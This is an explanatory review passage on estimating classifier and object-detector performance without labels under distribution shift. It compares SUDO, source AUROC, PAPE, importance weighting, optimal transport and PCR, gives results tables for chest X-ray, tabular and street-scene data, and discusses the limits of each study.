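The final score summarizes the absolute differences, with more weight on the groups with the most extreme probabilities. A good model separates ill from healthy patients, so its groups are less mixed. Because the score ignores the sign of the differences, a model that consistently confused ill and healthy patients could also score well.

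Larrea and colleagues tested the models both without extra training and with a small classifier trained on the source data. The table gives ρ with ten groups, next to ρ for AUROC on the held-out source images.

| Source data | Extra training | SUDO-based score | Source AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | No | 0.714 | 0.943 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Yes | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| NIH | No | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| NIH | Yes | 0.943 | 0.829 |
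| CheXpert | No | 0.943 | 0.886 |
| CheXpert | Yes | 0.943 | 0.943 |

Source AUROC ranks the models better in three of the six tests and worse in two. Its average ρ is also slightly higher, at 0.934 compared with 0.895. Mahbub and Biswas also found source AUROC hard to beat in their study of 44 chest X-ray models.

Six models are too few to separate the two methods. Swapping one neighboring pair in a perfect ranking lowers ρ from 1 to 0.943, and swapping three separate pairs lowers it to 0.829. Some of these models have nearly equal AUROCs on the target, so their order could easily change with a different sample of patients. Pure guessing is unlikely to produce a ρ of 0.943, since only 6 of the 720 possible orders do that well. But anyone would expect general-purpose CLIP to do worst on X-rays, so a better baseline puts CLIP last and orders the other five at random, which gives an average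 ρ of 0.43.

The three sources don't provide three independent tests either, because they share the same six models and target images. Without extra training, the models' predictions don't depend on the source, so the true ranking of the models is the same for all three.

The better evidence for the score comes from tests with fewer held-out source images. With 100 images from NIH, its average ρ was 0.911, compared with 0.749 for source AUROC. With 50 images from MIMIC-CXR, the averages were 0.683 and 0.605. Source AUROC is noisy when estimated from so few images, so it makes sense that target data would help. However, Larrea and colleagues reduced only the held-out images and kept the full training portion, which for MIMIC-CXR is about 30,000 labeled X-rays. A hospital with that many labels could hold out more of them. The CheXpert test, with 563 labeled images in total, is closer to what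 a hospital with few labels would face.

### Tables of customers, patients and loans

Many companies classify tabular data, such as customer or loan records, often with decision-tree models rather than neural networks. Estimators may rank differently on these models. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, tested binary classifiers on synthetic datasets with covariate shift. Average confidence, one of the weakest methods in the image tests, beat more complex estimators in many cases, but the ranking varied greatly from case to case.

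Average confidence can estimate accuracy under covariate shift because a classifier that gives the correct probability for every input stays calibrated when only the mix of inputs changes. Calibration on the source data as a whole is not enough, because errors in the classifier's probabilities may cancel out only in the source mix.

In *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025) propose PAPE, an estimator for binary classifiers on tabular data. It can estimate any measure based on the confusion matrix (the counts of correct and incorrect predictions for each class), including accuracy, sensitivity and F1. PAPE assumes covariate shift, and an error in the data itself can break that assumption.

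In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) show how much damage such an error can do. They predicted which users would cancel a music subscription. In one scenario, users actually became less active. In another, a failed database join replaced the activity records of half the users with zeros. Recorded activity falls in both scenarios, but only the real drop makes cancellation more likely.

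They compared two estimators against a baseline that assumes F1 hasn't changed. Importance weighting gives more weight to the labeled source rows that resemble the target rows. Optimal transport matches each target row to source rows and copies their labels. (COT instead matches predicted probabilities to class labels.) The table shows the error in estimated F1, in percentage points.

| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
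|---|---|---|---|
| User behavior | 12 | 1 | 41 |
| Failed join | 9 | 16 | 5 |
| Both | 6 | 11 | 36 |

Each estimator worked well for one cause, but for the other it was worse than using no estimator. Importance weighting treats the users with zeros as truly inactive and therefore likely to cancel, while optimal transport treats truly inactive users as active but with wrong records. When both causes were present, assuming no change gave the smallest error.

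Leest and colleagues propose recreating the known data faults in labeled source data, then weighting the rows to match the target population. They tested this on 12 datasets from the TableShift benchmark and on subscription, taxi trip and loan data, using linear models, decision trees and neural networks. The next table gives some of the errors they reported when values were missing and the population had also changed.

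| Data and measure | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Faults and population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TableShift, accuracy | 3.38 | 2.55 | 5.79 | 1.70 |
| TableShift, F1 | 4.81 | 3.99 | 12.22 | 2.63 |
| Subscriptions, accuracy | 13.45 | 4.87 | 6.27 | 2.95 |
| Subscriptions, F1 | 11.21 | 9.87 | 15.71 | 6.84 |
| Loans, F1 | 2.90 | 3.45 | 4.22 | 3.39 |

The combined method usually had the smallest error, but it had an advantage because the researchers created the faults and specified which ones were present. With four simultaneous faults, it beat importance weighting once the researchers specified one of them. In a simulated 12-week deployment, it missed a sharp drop in F1 in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled from the previous week. The injected faults hadn't caused that drop.

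On TableShift, assuming that accuracy had not changed gave an error of only 3.4 points, so an estimator could not do much better. The comparison also leaves out ATC, DoC and COT, so it doesn't show how they would rank on tabular data.

### Finding objects in street scenes

An object detector draws a box around each car or person in a picture and gives each box a confidence. The usual measure of its performance is mean average precision (mAP), which depends on how many objects it finds, how many of its boxes are false alarms, and how closely the boxes fit. Average confidence is a poor guide to mAP because it leaves out missed objects, which have no boxes. If fog hides all but the nearest car, the detector might find only that one, with high confidence, and average confidence would rise while mAP fell. Confidence can also mislead when a box has the right label but is in the wrong place.

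*Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) uses boxes that detectors normally discard. A detector first proposes many overlapping boxes, then keeps the most confident one in each cluster. The paper's method, PCR, computes two scores from the discarded boxes. When the kept box has high confidence, many confident discarded boxes around it are a good sign, because the detector has found the same object repeatedly. When the kept box has low confidence, discarded boxes that closely match its position are a bad sign, because the detector keeps returning to a region that probably contains no object. A linear regression turns the two scores into an estimated mAP.

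Yoo and colleagues used ten collections of vehicle images and nine of pedestrian images. They left out one collection at a time, fitted the regression on altered versions of the others, and estimated mAP on the unaltered images in the collection they had left out. They tested four detectors and two ways of altering the images. The table gives the root mean squared error, which counts large errors more heavily than MAE does.

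| Method | Vehicles | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| PCR | 4.61 | 3.57 |
| Box stability | 6.94 | 6.22 |
| Average confidence | 9.27 | 6.03 |
| ATC | 9.17 | 6.62 |
| Entropy | 8.62 | 7.56 |

(The paper's text gives 5.03 and 3.60 for PCR, but the results for individual detectors average to the values here.) Box stability, an earlier method for detectors, randomly switches off some of the network's features and measures how far the boxes move. On vehicles, combining it with PCR gave a lower error than either method alone.

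ATC did only slightly better than average confidence on vehicles and worse on pedestrians, so its advantage in image classification did not carry over to detection. The errors were also large relative to the range of mAP, which ran only from near 0% to 40% on the corrupted vehicle images. ATC's error for one detector was 14.1 points when the researchers fitted the regression on those images.

The choice of alterations mattered nearly as much as the choice of method. On vehicles, PCR's average error was 3.5 points when Yoo and colleagues fitted the regression on an earlier set of alterations, which included rotation and inverted brightness, and 5.7 when they used corruptions such as fog and blur. Box stability's error rose from 4.9 to 9.0 points. Both methods also did worse with corruptions on pedestrians, although Yoo and colleagues argue that corruptions are more realistic than the earlier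 alterations.
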